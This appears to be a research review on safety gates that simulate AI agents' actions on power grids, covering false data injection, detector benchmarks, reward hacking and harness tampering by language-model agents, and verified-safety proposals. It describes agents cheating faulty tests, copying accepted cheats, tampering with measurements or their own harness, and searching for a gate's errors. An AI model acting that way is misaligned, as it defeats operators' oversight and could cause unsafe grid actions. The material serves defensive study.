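Goodhart's law states the same idea more loosely: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimising the measure too far does not help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, which is how often very large errors occur. The law is more likely to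 hold when the tail is long. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the outcome also depends on how the discrepancy relates to the goal. In one of its examples, large discrepancies tend to occur where the true goal is low, and maximising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

### A worked example

Suppose a line has a limit of 100 megawatts, and every candidate action would actually take it to 105. The gate's prediction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 megawatts. The gate approves a candidate if its prediction is 100 or less, so the prediction must be at least 5 megawatts, or one standard deviation, too low. That happens 16% of the time.

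If the agent tries ten such candidates, with independent errors, each fails 84% of the time, but all ten fail only about 18% of the time (0.841 to the tenth power). At least one therefore passes about 82% of the time, even though all ten are unsafe and the gate is as accurate as before.

A safety margin makes the gate harder to pass. With a margin of one standard deviation, the gate rejects any action whose predicted flow is above 95 megawatts.

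| Unsafe candidates tried | No margin | Margin of 5 MW | Margin of 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 40% | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |

A larger margin makes the gate refuse more safe actions. An action that would really take the line to 95 megawatts is safe, but the gate refuses it 16% of the time with no margin, 50% with a margin of 5 megawatts and 84% with a margin of 10. An agent with a strict gate will also have more refusals to work around, so it may try more candidates.

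Searching helps less when the gate's errors are correlated across candidates. If the gate underestimates the line's present flow, it makes the same error for every candidate, so ten candidates that affect the line equally will all pass or all fail. The chance that any passes is then 16%, as for a single candidate. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the chance for ten candidates is about 54%. But a shared error that favours approval also persists, so once an agent has found one wrongly approved action, similar ones will probably pass until somebody corrects the model.

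Language models solving mathematics problems show a comparable effect. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that one small model solves an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems. Adding more checkers also helps less when their errors are correlated. In the same work, a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

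### What a gate's approvals are worth

The chance that something unsafe passes is only part of the problem. An operator also needs to know what share of the approved actions is safe. Let p be the share of candidates that are safe, τ the share of safe candidates that the gate approves, and f the unsafe-approval rate. The safe share of approvals is

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the safe candidates would take the line to 95 megawatts and the unsafe ones to 105. With no margin, τ is 84% and f is 16%, whatever share of the candidates is safe. If 95% of candidates are safe, 99% of approved candidates are safe. If only 5% are safe, perhaps because the agent is looking for a cheap remedy where few exist, only 22% of approved candidates are safe.

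Iyengar proves that trying more candidates does not raise this share. For an agent that draws N independent candidates and submits one of those the checker accepts, the probability of a correct result is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

where a is the chance that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the result levels off at a/s, the precision of the checker. The gap can be wide. On one set of mathematics problems, at least one of a model's many attempts was right for 98% of the problems, but a majority vote among the attempts picked a right answer for only about 43%.

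*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives a reason to cap resubmissions. The researchers had language models write programs until one passed a set of tests, then ran a larger, hidden set on that program. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one as a loss of between 0 and 8. Even ignoring the cost of computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it was zero for a weak model when the loss for a wrong program was high. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and programs that eventually pass on hard tasks are more likely to be wrong.

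A cap on attempts works only if someone counts them. An action gate normally returns the same verdict when it simulates the same action on the same state, but each new state estimate contains new noise, so an identical request may fail now and pass a minute later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the equivalent fault in software testing, where a pipeline that reruns its checks until they pass, and keeps no record of the failures, accumulates work that passed by luck.

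### How much the agent must know about the gate

The selection effect is less alarming than it looks in the table, because an agent can select for the gate's errors only if it has information about them, either from the gate's verdicts or from a model that makes similar errors.

Suppose the agent has ten candidate actions, all of which would take the line to 105 megawatts. It rates them with its own model and submits only the one it rates safest. If its model's errors are unrelated to the gate's, the agent tends to pick a candidate that its own model overrates, and the gate still approves only 16% of submissions. If the agent has an exact copy of the gate's model and state estimate, the gate approves 82%. If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gate approves about 40%.

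A cap on resubmissions therefore limits what the agent can learn from the gate's verdicts, but does little against an agent that can run the gate's simulation privately. Operators could easily grant that access for a good reason, because it helps the agent waste fewer requests.

Larger violations are also less likely to be approved. If errors are normally distributed, an action that is unsafe by four standard deviations, which here means a flow of 120 megawatts, has only about a 3% chance of getting at least one approval in 1,000 independent attempts. Search would then mostly find modest overloads. But this conclusion depends on the tail of the error distribution, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result implies. A wrongly recorded switch may barely change most predictions but make a few of them wrong by a large amount, and a search may find those few.

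### Planners that exploit errors in a learned model

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns which actions earn a reward, ran into this problem when they began to plan with world models. A world model is trained on data to predict how an environment will respond to an action. A planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and carries out the one with the best predicted result.

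*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works on the safety of world models. Two of the methods it covers, MOPO and MOReL (both 2020), address planning with a model trained on a fixed set of records. The planner can choose actions that rarely appear in the records, where the model has little data to base its predictions on. If the model overestimates how well such an action will turn out, the planner is likely to pick it. Small errors also accumulate as the planner looks further ahead, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction.

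One response is for the model to estimate its own uncertainty and for the planner to avoid actions where that uncertainty is high. COMBO, which the review cites and which also works from fixed records, found cases where these estimates were too unreliable to guide the planner. Even a model whose confidence is right on average may be overconfident about the plans the planner selects. CAP (2022) examined how a plan's real cumulative cost can differ from a learned model's estimate, which means that a plan can meet a safety limit in the model but exceed it in reality.

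Most of this evidence comes from simulated tasks, and many of the studies measured reward rather than harm. Wang and colleagues also caution that these studies do not show that the model caused every later failure. Unlike a learned model, a gate that uses the equations of circuit theory does not depend on earlier examples of an action, but it is still less accurate under some conditions. The DC model assumes small differences in voltage angle, and an agent that looks for ways to move more power through existing lines may favour heavy loading, where that assumption is weaker.

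Many model errors are harmless, as are many errors in the estimated state. The review calls an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether a plan is feasible or which plan ranks as safest. Good average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of safety, because it barely measures the few errors near a limit. The review cites work showing that a model that predicts the next step more accurately does not necessarily give better control.

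Errors can also fall mostly on the cautious side. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of automatic checks for software written by coding agents. Of 28 defects in the checks, 24 made them reject good work and 2 made them accept bad work. Only accepting bad work leads directly to an unsafe approval, but wrong refusals still matter when an agent is searching, because each one prompts another attempt and leaves fewer good options that can pass. In 27 of the 28 cases, the investigators first blamed the model and found the fault in the check only on review.

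### Agents that satisfy a test without doing the task

Experiments with language-model agents provide more direct evidence. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass in a forbidden way.

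The design is an extreme case of the selection effect, because no correct work could pass and an agent could pass only with wrong work. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents placed in teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by others. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In a separate comparison, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents without it.

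Seeing a cheat succeed had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the team's shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted entry signals that cheating is allowed, and that any entry, accepted or not, shows how to do it.

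Agents that share a log may therefore pool what they learn about an action gate's errors. A cap of three attempts per agent would allow a group of 100 agents 300 attempts. Vaid also placed agents in 12 networks of 256. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. No entry carried an "accepted" label. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the overall cheating rate after three rounds from 30% to 12%.

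The behaviour did not always carry over to new work. In a single conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Models also differed in how often they cheated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The ranking may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. Still, the result shows that an agent can find a checker's error and report it instead of using it.

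These rates do not carry over to power grids, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and a real safety check approves many safe actions. Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests, which would deny agents the feedback a search depends on.

### Altered measurements and misleading reports

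If people reward a system for good readings and the system can influence those readings, a search for high reward may find ways to change the readings without improving what they measure. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) calls this measurement tampering when the system interferes with sensors or data collection, and reward tampering when it changes the reward calculation.

Paul Christiano and colleagues described the problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. In their scenario, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people judge its success from sensors. A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets the same rating as a plan that only makes the sensors show a diamond.

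*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a test for detectors. It contains four text datasets in which each example has several measurements of one outcome. One dataset is based on a simulated vault, and another consists of stories about an AI with a profit target and an auditor. In a trusted portion of the data, the measurements always match the truth. In the rest, the measurements sometimes all indicate success when the outcome did not occur. The detector has to tell these false successes from real ones without seeing the true outcomes for the untrusted portion.

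The measurements were identical in both cases, so they could not be used alone to tell the cases apart, just as a residual test cannot flag readings that fit the grid's model. The detectors also used the description of what had happened and the internal activity of a language model trained to predict the measurements. Some detectors beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets, but did worse than a detector trained on the true answers. On the fourth, which asked whether a program was correct, none came much closer than the baselines to that detector's performance. Roger and colleagues constructed the false successes themselves, so their work tested detection but did not measure how often a system would tamper.

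Later work has looked for tampering in the output of real systems. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the software that runs a language model and may also score and record its results. The system keeps the versions that score best. The paper defined tampering as a change that breaks an integrity condition, such as the requirement that a stored result match the event it describes. It then used a language model to audit the published runs of five systems.

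| System | Iterations with at least one tampering finding |
|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% |
| DGM | 63.1% |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% |
| AFlow | 18.3% |

ScientistOne is an automated research system that changes its workspace but not its own harness. The rates may be too high or too low. On test cases with known answers, the auditor located 75% of the planted tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless changes designed to look like tampering. One iteration can contain many changes, each of which might cause a false alarm, so the share of iterations with a finding may be too high. The definition also ignores intent and whether the change raised the score, so a finding may be a careless edit.

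Even careless edits can accumulate if the selection process does not remove them. In HyperAgents and DGM, which ran for 80 to 100 iterations, changes flagged within the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents. Those agents averaged 5.2 and 3.5 findings respectively. In DGM, 30% of all findings concerned how results were recorded. The same process can happen with an action gate that takes its state, limits or test history from records an agent can edit, because a version of the agent whose edits make the grid look safer will get more approvals.

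## Tests of detectors on simulated grids

The theorems establish which errors a consistency check must miss. Researchers have used simulated grids to study three questions that the theorems leave open: how many readings such an error involves, how commercial software reacts to it, and how likely a detector with other information is to find it. Most of these studies use a small set of standard networks called the IEEE test systems. Liu and colleagues used five, with 9, 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses. The four smaller ones represent parts of a power company's network in the American Midwest in the early 1960s.

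### How many readings a hidden error involves

The 300-bus system had 1,122 simulated meters, which measured the power entering or leaving every bus and the flow on every line. To shift one chosen state value by a chosen amount without changing the residual, someone would have had to alter about 10 readings in most cases, or less than 1% of the total, and at most 27. Shifting ten values at once would have required altering between about 55 and 140 readings.

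These numbers are small because power grids are sparsely connected. A change at one bus directly affects only nearby readings, so only those readings have to be consistent with a false value.

The figure of 10 assumes a free choice among all the meters. Liu and colleagues also picked meters at random and checked whether any hidden change was possible using only those. A hidden change was almost never possible with fewer than 10% of the meters. With 30%, it was possible in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus system and 10% on the 118-bus system. Random meter faults are therefore unlikely to stay hidden. A fault in a data feed that supplies all the readings from one area is more worrying, because those readings have to agree with one another.

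The simulations assumed that the attacker had network knowledge and meter access that the researchers describe as hard to obtain, so these figures do not estimate how often false data injection would succeed in practice.

### A test on control-room software

Control centres generally use the nonlinear AC model, to which the linear theorem does not strictly apply. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) therefore tested a state-of-the-art energy management system, the software a control centre uses to monitor and run a grid. Their example network had 14 substations, 27 buses and 40 branches (lines and transformers). They calculated false readings from a linear approximation and gave them to the system's own estimator. In the cases they studied, very large errors passed without causing the estimator to raise an alarm or fail to reach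 an answer, either of which would have alerted the operators.

The gap between the two models matters more for large errors. Suppose, for example, that a line's true flow is 1,000 megawatts times the sine of the angle difference between its ends, and a linear model replaces the sine with the angle itself.

| Angle difference (radians) | Flow in the linear model | True flow | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
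| 0.1 | 100.0 MW | 99.8 MW | 0.2 MW |
| 0.3 | 300.0 MW | 295.5 MW | 4.5 MW |
| 0.5 | 500.0 MW | 479.4 MW | 20.6 MW |

If the meter's noise has a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, the first gap is too small to distinguish from the noise, but the third is large enough. Tripling the angle makes the gap about 27 times as large, so the gap left by false readings that fit only the linear model grows quickly with the size of the error.

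Teixeira and colleagues describe two limits of a linear approximation. It holds only near the state for which it was calculated, and the state of a grid changes constantly. It also ignores constraints that an estimator may place on some quantities. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a change that is hidden in one state of the grid remains hidden in others. The nonlinearity of a real grid thus leaves less room for hidden errors, but a gate's designer cannot rely on it for protection. Adding meters or securing some existing ones offered more protection, because either step made hidden changes much harder to produce.

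The study covered one network and one software product. It shows that the linear theory can describe working software well, but not how often it does.

### What the detectors of 2026 look for

Newer methods of producing false data use machine learning. A program trained on past readings generates false readings that look normal, without an explicit model of the network. Several detectors published in 2025 and 2026 are designed to find traces left by this process.

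Most of these studies report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are genuine) and recall (the share of altered readings that raise an alarm). F1 is high only if both are high. It also depends on the share of test cases that are altered. If half are altered, a detector that raises an alarm every time scores 67%.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks*, use the loops in the network. In the DC model, the differences in voltage angle around a closed loop add up to zero, and this ties together the flows on its lines. If three identical lines join three buses in a triangle, the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 equals the flow from 1 to 2 plus the flow from 2 to 3:

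P₁₂ + P₂₃ − P₁₃ = 0

Flows of 30, 20 and 50 megawatts obey the rule because the first two add up to the third. The detector needs to know which lines form each loop, but it does not need accurate records of the lines' electrical properties because it learns each line's weight in the rule from past readings.

It did better on larger networks. Against four kinds of machine-generated false data, its F1 scores were 44–50% on 14 buses, 92–96% on 30, about 99% on 57 and over 99% on 118. The researchers attribute the improvement to the larger number of loops, since the 14-bus system has only seven. On that system, a general-purpose neural network did better against two of the four kinds. On 118 buses, a standard statistical method that did not use the loops scored 94–99%, so the loops made the largest difference on the 30- and 57-bus networks.

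In a second paper, *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) look for changes small enough to pass as meter noise. Some combinations of state values barely affect the readings, so a tiny change in the readings can mean a large error in the state. In one simulation, such changes moved the estimated state by more than 5% while the residual stayed low. The detector learns which combinations of readings normally stay close to zero and checks for departures. It worked until the standard deviation of the noise reached about 0.01 per unit, which is 1 megawatt on a grid where one unit is 100 megawatts. Above that level, none of the detectors compared could reliably tell altered readings from normal variation. With half of the 20 meters missing on the 14-bus system, the detector's average F1 score was still about 70%.

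The simplest of the new signals is a lack of noise. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) notes that a program trained to reproduce past readings learns their regular patterns but cannot predict each meter's random error. The program tends to leave that error out, so its readings fit the network model too well, which can be grounds for suspicion.

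The ordinary bad-data test raises an alarm only when the residuals are too large, so Liu, Wu and Liu added a lower threshold to catch residuals that are too small. On the AC version of the 14-bus system, the test statistic for normal readings had a median of about 40, and the new test raised an alarm when the statistic was below 25 or above about 60. It detected 89–93% of three kinds of machine-generated data on the 14-bus system and 99% on the 118-bus system, with false-alarm rates of 4.0% and 4.1%. The ordinary test detected at most 5% at a similar false-alarm rate, so it did no better than chance.

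Whether a test looked for residuals too far from the centre of the normal range or too close to it mattered more than how sophisticated the test was. Three standard machine-learning outlier detectors, applied to the same residuals, detected at most 6% of cases because they looked for residuals far from the normal ones, and the residuals in these cases were too close to the centre.

Another approach is to reduce the damage from false readings instead of raising an alarm. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on unaltered data to estimate the state of the 118-bus system. The training penalised both errors in the estimated state and violations of the AC power equations, and the balance between the two penalties was adjusted as the network learned. When they gave the network false readings that were consistent with the physics,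 its average error was 55% lower than that of a version with a fixed balance. They compared it with other neural networks, but not with the least-squares estimator that control centres use.

| Signal | Test system | False-alarm rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken loop rules | 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses | F1 reported instead | F1 from 44–50% (14 buses) to over 99% (118) |
| Small departures from learned patterns | 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses | F1 reported instead | Effective up to noise of about 0.01 per unit |
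| Missing noise | 14 and 118 buses, AC | 4.0–4.1% | 89–99% detected |
| Physics-informed estimate | 118 buses, AC | Not applicable, as it raises no alarm | Average error 55% below the fixed-balance version |

A lower average error does not necessarily change a gate's decision. In the earlier example, altered readings lowered a line's estimated flow from 85 megawatts to 70, and an action added 20. If a better estimator cut this 15-megawatt error by 55%, the estimate would be about 78. The gate would then predict a flow of 98 and still approve the action, which would take the line to 105, above its rating of 100.

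### Do these detectors overcome the limit?

These results do not contradict the theorem, which concerns changes of the form Hc. Such changes leave the residual unchanged, but most of the false data in these tests did not have that form. In the triangle of lines, raising the reading for the first flow from 30 to 36 breaks the loop rule by 6. If the reading for the flow from bus 1 to bus 3 also rises, from 50 to 56, the rule holds again and the loop detector cannot detect the change. Li, Xiao and colleagues explain their success the same way, saying that a program that learns from past readings only approximates the network's structure and so makes errors that can be detected.

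The test for missing noise has the same limit. If someone adds Hc to genuine readings, the genuine noise remains, so the residual is neither too large nor too small. The test works against data a program has generated from scratch. It could therefore be useful at an action gate that receives an agent's report, since flows the agent calculated instead of measuring would also fit the model too well. Liu, Wu and Liu do not study attackers who adapt to their test, and leave this to future work.

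Such footprints may also shrink as more data becomes available. In the low-magnitude paper, Li, Xiao and colleagues prove that the part of a learned change that breaks the physics shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of past readings available, so four times as much data halves it. They argue that the defender still has an advantage, because the detector can cancel much of its own estimation error and the attacker cannot.

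Some detectors catch changes that leave the residual untouched because they use information that the theorem leaves out. As a baseline, Liu, Wu and Liu trained three detectors on raw readings, using examples of changes of the form Hc that shifted one or two state values by 5%. The detectors scored at least 96% on further changes of the same kind. The altered readings were physically possible, but they differed from the usual readings the detectors had learned. The detectors did much worse on machine-generated data, where one scored zero in all six tests and the best scored between 52% and 69%. The physics-informed estimator of Falas and colleagues also relies on what it learned from normal states, so it should have more trouble correcting a false state that resembles a normal one.

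Detectors can also compare readings over time. In *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2025) compare each reading with what the previous two imply. They prove a limit on false alarms when the interference is intermittent, and a low rate of missed changes when the interference exceeds a minimum strength. These results apply to linear control systems in general, and they do not cover small or continuous changes.

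Data from the plant can also reveal changes that are hidden at the control station. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a detector at the plant with one at the control station. An attacker would find it difficult to evade both at once, and the difference between the detectors' responses helps to distinguish a fault from an attack.

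### The burden of false alarms

A control centre that runs its estimator every five minutes runs it 288 times a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, noise alone would cause about three alarms a day, or some 1,050 a year. At the 4% rate in the missing-noise test, it would cause 11 or 12 a day.

Genuine cases are rare, so most alarms would be false. Suppose that false data reach the estimator for one hour a year, which is 12 runs, and the detector catches all of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 1 alarm in 90 is genuine. An F1 score does not reflect this problem if half the test cases are altered. A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate has an F1 score of 99% in such a test, but about 2% if only one run in 10,000 is altered.

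Operators could raise the threshold until they got only one false alarm a month, a rate of about 0.012% per run. In the shop with two tills, the threshold would rise from 6.63 to about 14.9, so the discrepancy of 6, which produced a sum of 12, would pass. Researchers would also need far more data to verify such a low rate. Liu, Wu and Liu measured false alarms on 1,200 normal sets of readings for each system, and a detector with that rate would raise an average of 0.14 false alarms on that many sets.

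False alarms are less of a problem for an action gate than for a human operator, because the gate can refuse a safe action and reconsider it five minutes later. But the agent may also resubmit an unsafe action. If a detector catches 89% of altered readings and its errors are independent from run to run, an agent that submits the same action on ten successive runs has a 69% chance of avoiding an alarm at least once. With 99% detection, the chance is still almost 10%. A gate can prevent this by staying closed after an alarm until someone has found the cause, but then three false alarms a day would each block safe actions until someone had investigated.

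### One model for the data and the verdict

These rates all assume that the detector's model of the grid is correct. Liu and colleagues took both the network model and the readings from MATPOWER, a program for calculating power flows, so their tests could measure how many readings a hidden error involves but could hardly have contradicted the theorem. Most of the newer studies also generate their readings from a simulated network whose layout and line properties are known exactly, then add noise of a chosen kind. Such tests include no wrongly recorded switches and no lines whose true properties differ from the records.

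Even a wrong assumption about noise can change the results considerably. When Liu, Wu and Liu simulated correlated errors between meters, the ordinary bad-data test raised false alarms on 22% of normal readings instead of the intended 5%. If the test runs every five minutes, that is about 63 false alarms a day. They set the thresholds of their own test using normal data with the same noise. This kept its false-alarm rate between 4% and 6% when the noise was correlated or not normally distributed, but its detection rate fell to 70–88%. A classifier trained on labelled examples of false data still detected about 99% of false data, with a false-alarm rate of 6–10%.

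Changes in the network cause a similar problem. In the triangle of lines, suppose that engineers halve the reactance of the line between buses 1 and 2 (reactance is the property that limits the flow for a given angle difference). The rule becomes

0.5P₁₂ + P₂₃ − P₁₃ = 0

Flows of 40, 20 and 40 megawatts obey the new rule but break the old one by 20 megawatts. A detector that still used the old rule would raise an alarm on accurate readings. Li, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a detector has to relearn the relations after such a change. Someone has to notice the change, and the readings used for relearning have to be genuine.

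*Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) does vary the network. It trained a detector on up to ten layouts of the 14-bus system and tested it on five others. With residuals as its input, the detector had an F1 score of about 99%, even after training on a single layout. A detector that used the raw readings levelled off near 50%. The residual-based detector also averaged above 98% on all four systems in the study. Residuals transfer better because the estimator has already accounted for the layout when it calculates the expected readings. That advantage depends on the estimator having the right layout. If its records show a closed switch as open, the residual also contains the effect of that error, and a detector trained on correct layouts has had no examples to teach it to distinguish the error from an attack.

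## Experiments with simulated checks whose model is wrong

Researchers have begun to measure how often a simulated check approves unsafe actions when its model is wrong. They have tested a check on a small simulated grid, an assistant for control-room staff, and checks that use a trained model instead of equations to screen the actions of software agents.

### What a correct model guarantees

The case for a simulated check is very strong if its model is right. Rafy proves that TwinGridShield lets no command break a limit if every command passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the simulation is exact. This holds because the gate releases a command only if the predicted result meets every limit, and an exact simulation predicts the real result.

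This argument does not depend on the agent. It holds if the agent is confused or follows instructions an attacker has hidden in a work order. It also holds if the agent searches for harmful actions the gate will approve, because no such actions exist when the gate's model is perfect. The argument extends to a sequence of actions, as long as the gate gets a fresh grid state before each one and nothing else, such as a rise in demand, pushes the grid outside its limits between them.

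*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same kind of assurance for AI systems in general. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not. In TwinGridShield, the DC model serves as the world model, the operating limits are the specification, and the comparison of predicted flows with those limits is a simple verifier for one action at a time.

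This guarantee depends on the model too, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how doubt about the model accumulates. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A gate that checks one action every five minutes checks 288 a day. If ε is 0.1%, the formula guarantees only a 75% chance of a day without a violation. Raising that to 99% requires an ε of about 0.0035%, or one error in 29,000 steps. The relevant ε is the error rate for the actions the agent submits, which a search can push well above the rate for ordinary actions.

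For quantities that nobody can predict precisely, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model specify a set of possibilities and that the verifier prove safety for all of them. If a line's true rating lies somewhere between 80 and 100 megawatts, for example, the check has to use 80. The guarantee then holds for any rating in that range, but the check rejects many actions that would have been safe.

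### Objections to the guarantee, and its present state

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the scheme only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into working out directly what could go wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's authors, later replied to this and other criticism.

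In the original paper, Dalrymple and colleagues respond to a related objection, that the world is too complex to model. They argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on some assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would itself need an accurate model, so accurate models must be possible. This last argument fits deliberate harm better than accidents. An agent can overload a line because its model is poor. Even if an AI system does have an accurate model, a verifier that cannot read the model cannot use it.

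Dalrymple also launched a programme on this approach, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025. According to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency still believed in the vision, but frontier AI had progressed faster than expected, so it would broaden its mathematical tools instead of investing in specialised AI systems to use them. The programme, which Nora Ammann now directs, also plans to apply the tools to cybersecurity (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA cancelled the part that was to develop a general-purpose workflow for safeguarded AI, so the programme is now further from testing the whole scheme on a physical system such as a grid.

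### TwinGridShield with a right model and a wrong one

Rafy tested TwinGridShield on the IEEE 14-bus system, which has five generators and 20 branches. Each trial used a different pattern of demand. The standard data for this system include no useful line ratings, so Rafy set each rating at 1.35 times the branch's normal flow, with a minimum of 25 megawatts.

A random program took the place of the AI agent. It had an 84% probability of choosing an unsafe action in each of 500 trials that represented an agent under attack, and a 6% probability in each of 500 ordinary trials. The 84% is a setting of the experiment, so it doesn't show how often attackers can mislead a real language model. Rafy then compared which actions would have reached the equipment under four policies.

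| Policy | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| Release everything | 421 |
| Check only the form of the command | 421 |
| Block proposals with suspicious wording | 210 |
| Simulate the result (TwinGridShield) | 0 |

Checking the form of the commands stopped none of the unsafe ones, because all of them were correctly formed. The text filter caught openly hostile instructions but missed disguised ones and those planted in retrieved documents. The gate stopped every unsafe command because it calculated the consequences, regardless of the wording. It also blocked no safe actions and took a median of 0.18 milliseconds to run.

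As Rafy points out, the finding of zero unsafe releases has limited meaning. The experiment decided which actions were truly unsafe using the same DC model, state and ratings that the gate used to decide which to release, so any disagreement would have been a programming error. The test therefore shows that the software applies its rule correctly. Its statistical upper limit of 0.76% on the release rate allows for chance in the choice of trials but not for errors in the model.

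Rafy therefore ran a second experiment on 1,000 new proposals, in which the gate kept its original model while the simulated reality changed. In one version, the true load at each bus was higher or lower than the load the gate used by a random amount. In the other, every true branch rating was the same percentage below the modelled rating.

| Size of the mismatch | Unsafe actions approved, load errors | Unsafe actions approved, ratings too high |
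|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The unsafe-approval rate reached almost a third. Rafy left out trials in which the changed grid was already outside its limits before the agent acted. At 20%, this removed 159 of the 1,000 trials with lower ratings. In those trials, an operator with the same wrong ratings would have had a dangerous grid even if the agent had done nothing.

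### Why one-sided errors do more damage

Random load errors partly cancel. Suppose a line rated at 110 megawatts feeds four towns that each use 25 megawatts according to the records. Each town's true demand is equally likely to be anywhere within 20% of the recorded value. The line is overloaded only if the four errors average more than 10%, which has a probability of 1 in 24, or about 4%. If one town used all 100 megawatts, the probability would be 25%.

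If the loads are right but the true rating is 20% below the recorded one, at 88 megawatts, the line is overloaded every time. Nothing offsets the error, and in Rafy's test it affects every branch at once. Load errors can also add up across the grid when they share a cause. For example, if a heatwave raises demand everywhere and the gate still uses yesterday's figures, it underestimates every load. In the DC model, if demand and generation are all 20% higher than the gate assumes, every flow is also 20% higher, which causes the same overloads as ratings about 17% lower. Rafy did not test that case.

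One-sided errors also give control-room staff no warning. In the ratings test, the gate's only errors were approvals of unsafe actions. It could not refuse a safe action, because the true ratings were lower than the modelled ones, so any flow above a modelled rating was also above the true one. Staff would therefore never see an unnecessary refusal that might alert them to the problem.

The random program that generated Rafy's proposals took no account of what the gate would approve. In the main experiment, it drew its unsafe actions from the eight most severe available, which are the easiest to recognise. An agent with a goal would produce a different mix. If the modelled rating is 100 megawatts and the true one is 80, the gate wrongly approves every action that takes the flow to between 80 and 100. An agent that tries to move as much power as possible through the line will aim just below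 100, even if it does not know that the rating is wrong, and the gate will wrongly approve its action each time.

A gate that checked against 80% of each modelled rating would have stopped the overloads in the ratings test. Rafy recommends such margins, along with checks that the measurements are recent. But to set the margin, the designer has to know how wrong the ratings may be, and the margin blocks safe actions on every line whose rating is right. The experiment leaves out voltage limits, wrongly recorded switches, cascading failures and sequences of actions.

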